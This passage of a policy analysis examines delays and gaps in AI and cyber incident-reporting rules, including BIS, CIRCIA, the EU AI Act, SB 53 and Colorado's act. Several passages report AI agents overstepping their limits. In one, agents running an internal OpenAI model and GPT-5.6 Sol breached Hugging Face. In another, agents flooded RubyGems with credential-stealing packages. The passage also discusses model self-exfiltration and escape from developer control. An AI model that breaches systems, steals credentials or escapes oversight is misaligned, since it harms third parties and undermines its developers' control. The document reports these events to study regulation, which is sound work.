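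AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an archive entry based on a November 2024 copy, describes the draft as not finalised. President Trump revoked the order two months later. BIS's regulatory agenda still listed the draft at the "final rule stage" in September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), but such a listing is not binding. The survey is the only collection BIS is known to have carried out.

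Revoking the order removed the instruction to write the rule but left the legal power behind it in place. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. A later president could therefore probably revive compute reporting without Congress, and a successor could end it just as easily.

BIS also published a final rule and then declined to enforce it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of advanced chips. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that it also restricted exports of the weights of models above a compute threshold. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the under secretary in charge told officials not to enforce the rule. In September 2025, the agenda still listed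 the formal rescission as unfinished.

Slow procedure alone does not explain these delays. In November 2026 BIS filed new controls on remote access to advanced chips, and they took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Whether the administration in office wants a rule is probably a better predictor of its start date than the rule's complexity.

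### The cyber incident law

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. The law requires companies in 16 sectors, such as energy and healthcare, to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. By November 2026 no company had to comply, because Congress had left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which companies and incidents the law covers.

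CISA proposed its answer in April 2024. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, list four kinds of reportable incident:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability;
- a serious effect on safety and resilience;
- a significant disruption of operations;
- a significant compromise of a third party.

Any one item in the definition is enough to trigger a report, even if the affected system is not itself critical infrastructure. Every item depends on an adjective that people can read differently. Companies objected that the definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The draft would have covered about 316,000 organisations, so even a small ambiguity could produce many reports.

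*US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CISA missed its statutory deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026. The consultation was late too. Inside Privacy's *CISA Announces Town Halls to Gather Input on CIRCIA Proposed Rule* listed meetings for March and April 2026 on questions including which incidents should count, but CISA held them in June. When participants asked for a narrower definition, officials repeatedly asked them to suggest wording.

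After missing a third target, CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still open on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the underlying law.

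Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that a federal AI law could repeat this. She found that the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026 uses "critical safety incident" and "severe risk" without defining them. The comparison fits only partly, because a frontier law would cover perhaps a dozen developers, and far fewer companies would dispute the wording. California, New York and Illinois also wrote their definitions into the statutes, which let California's reporting duty begin on the planned day. An analyst forecasting a federal incident-reporting duty should check whether the bill defines an incident or leaves that to an agency. If it leaves the definition to an agency, the analyst should assign a much lower probability to companies filing reports within two years.

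### Delays before a law begins

Legislators can also stop a rule from taking effect even when it needs no further definition. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was due to start on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June and then replaced it in May. A forecast in early 2024 that Colorado would pass a broad AI act would have been correct, but the original act's main duties never applied to any company.

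The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, came even closer to the planned start date. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Act's duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, would have applied. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

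The Omnibus did not postpone frontier developers' duties under Article 55, which had applied since August 2025, or the Commission's power to fine these developers from August 2026. A forecast that "the EU will delay the AI Act" was correct, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether OpenAI or Google still had to test models and report incidents.

The next table compares six duties with fixed dates. The draft compute-reporting rule is missing because BIS never set a start date for it.

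| Duty | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, frontier models | 2 August 2025 | Began on time |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Began on time |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 15 May 2025 | Officials told not to enforce it |
| CIRCIA | Final rule due October 2025 | Still under review in November 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | 1 February 2026 | Postponed, then replaced |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Postponed by at least a year |

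Two of the six began on time. If every on-time rate is assumed equally likely before counting these cases, the average estimate is about 38 percent, with an 80 percent range from 17 to 60 percent. That is probably too low, since these rules drew attention partly because they ran into trouble. The two that began on time are also the only ones aimed at testing and incident reporting by frontier developers. Using only those two, the estimate would be 75 percent, though two cases are too few for much confidence. New York's and Illinois's acts will provide the next evidence when they begin in January 2027.

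### EU enforcement and the definition of a serious incident

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's frontier duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine providers that refuse. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer in the first four months. The most visible activity has been companies sending information to the AI Office, which depends on what counts as a reportable incident.

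*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) argues that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" misses some model failures. An incident counts if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems set up for a particular use, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release.

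On a literal reading of the reporting rules, OpenAI had no duty to report the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, one of the year's best-known AI safety incidents. Nobody was hurt, and the platform is not critical infrastructure in EU law. "Property" seems to mean physical objects in this context, and the agents broke nothing physical.

The Commission reads the law more broadly. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as reportable, including "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights. LawAI argues that the word "self" covers cases where the model is the attacker. Signatories to the Code of Practice should likewise report a serious breach if their model's involvement indirectly led to it. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these duties, so a cautious developer would follow its reading.

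A second gap is that the Act clearly applies to models on the EU market but less clearly to models a company only uses internally. An internal OpenAI model was mainly responsible for the breach, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement made the whole incident reportable, including the internal model's part. If only internal models had taken part, the case for a duty to report would be weaker.

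OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI may not have reported the RubyGems incident because it read the law literally, or because it judged that the incident was not serious. The Commission also couldn't issue fines then, so the company's behaviour in May is weak evidence of what it would do now.

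California's definition of critical safety incidents has similar gaps. Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend a new definition that covers losses of control like the one at Hugging Face. LawAI proposes making stolen weights, a model's escape from its developer's controls and an autonomous cyberattack reportable even if no one is hurt. Outsiders can check whether such events occurred, whereas under SB 53 a developer must now judge whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

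LawAI would also extend the duty to every foundation model a frontier developer builds, because public data do not show whether the main model in the Hugging Face breach exceeded 10^26 FLOP. It would let the Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of incident by regulation. This could lead to delays like CISA's, but the risk is smaller because the basic list would stay in the statute and apply while officials argued over additions.

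### Weaker in practice

In December 2025 President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order against state AI laws. The order cannot repeal those laws, but it directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considers burdensome. States with laws on that list risk losing some federal broadband money.

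These measures could weaken SB 53 without amending it. A state that fears losing money might bring fewer cases, and a developer that expects the law to be overturned might delay spending on compliance. A judge could also suspend a law while a case continues. Suppose a court suspended New York's incident-reporting duty in January 2027 and an appeals court restored it a year later. A forecast that the law would survive would have been correct, even though the state could not enforce the duty during that year.

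Limited staff can have the same effect. Under OpenAI's proposed framework, CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it couldn't block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep up.

By a rough calculation, a shortage of evaluation teams could matter by 2028. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that developers will release 34 new models above 10^26 FLOP that year. Assuming one team needs six weeks per evaluation, four teams could complete about 35 a year, which is just enough if releases are evenly spaced. Three teams could complete 26, so about a quarter of the models would be released before their evaluations were finished, even though the law would stay at level 4 on the testing ladder. Any fixed deadline creates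 the same problem when several companies release models in the same month.

Khan also worries that developers could be freed from state duties before the federal ones work. Congress can override state laws on the day a federal act takes effect, but CAISI might need years to develop tests for hazards such as loss of control, which nobody has agreed how to measure. This is a reason to forecast the start of preemption and the start of federal testing separately, even if both are in the same bill.

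Authorities may also lack the power to follow up on incident reports. SB 53 makes later corrections to its short incident reports optional. LawAI points out that the act does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation, or to warn other developers whose models might fail in the same way. A developer could fully meet its reporting duty and the state could still know little about what went wrong.

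### Stricter in practice

Guidance can have the opposite effect, as the Commission's interpretation of "serious incident" shows. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code of Practice, and has promised them "increased trust" in return. In practice, the Code's fixed deadlines move signatories from level 1 to about level 2 on the incident scale.

Companies can use contracts to extend a duty to their suppliers. Fein and colleagues, who are lawyers, advise companies to prepare for CIRCIA by requiring suppliers to notify them promptly of incidents. A small software firm outside the law's scope could therefore have to report to a customer within hours, before the rule is final. Frontier developers might impose similar terms on data centres and testing contractors, since a 72-hour deadline is hard to meet if a supplier takes a week to report a breach.

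Similarly, the deviations that an Illinois auditor records could give the attorney general evidence for a case the state would otherwise never have known about. But Khan notes that, in OpenAI's version, an auditor would not check whether a developer's public report was complete or its redactions were justified.

Prosecutors and courts can apply old laws in new ways. LawAI sees a plausible case for using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, when a developer's agents break into other companies' systems. Courts would have to settle hard questions about whose intent counts. If a prosecution succeeded, developers in every state would legally have to contain their agents during tests, even without a new AI statute.

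The Defense Department has already used a broad reading of a 2018 law on supply-chain risks to exclude Anthropic. It did so in March 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Contractors could no longer use the models in work for the department. The law covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. An appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion and held that manipulation doesn't require bad intent, but a federal court in California read a similar definition in an older law to require it.

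LawAI argues that Congress meant the law to address covert tampering, not a supplier's open refusal. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. If the ruling stands, officials could use a law passed four years before ChatGPT appeared to threaten other developers with exclusion over restrictions they place on their own models.
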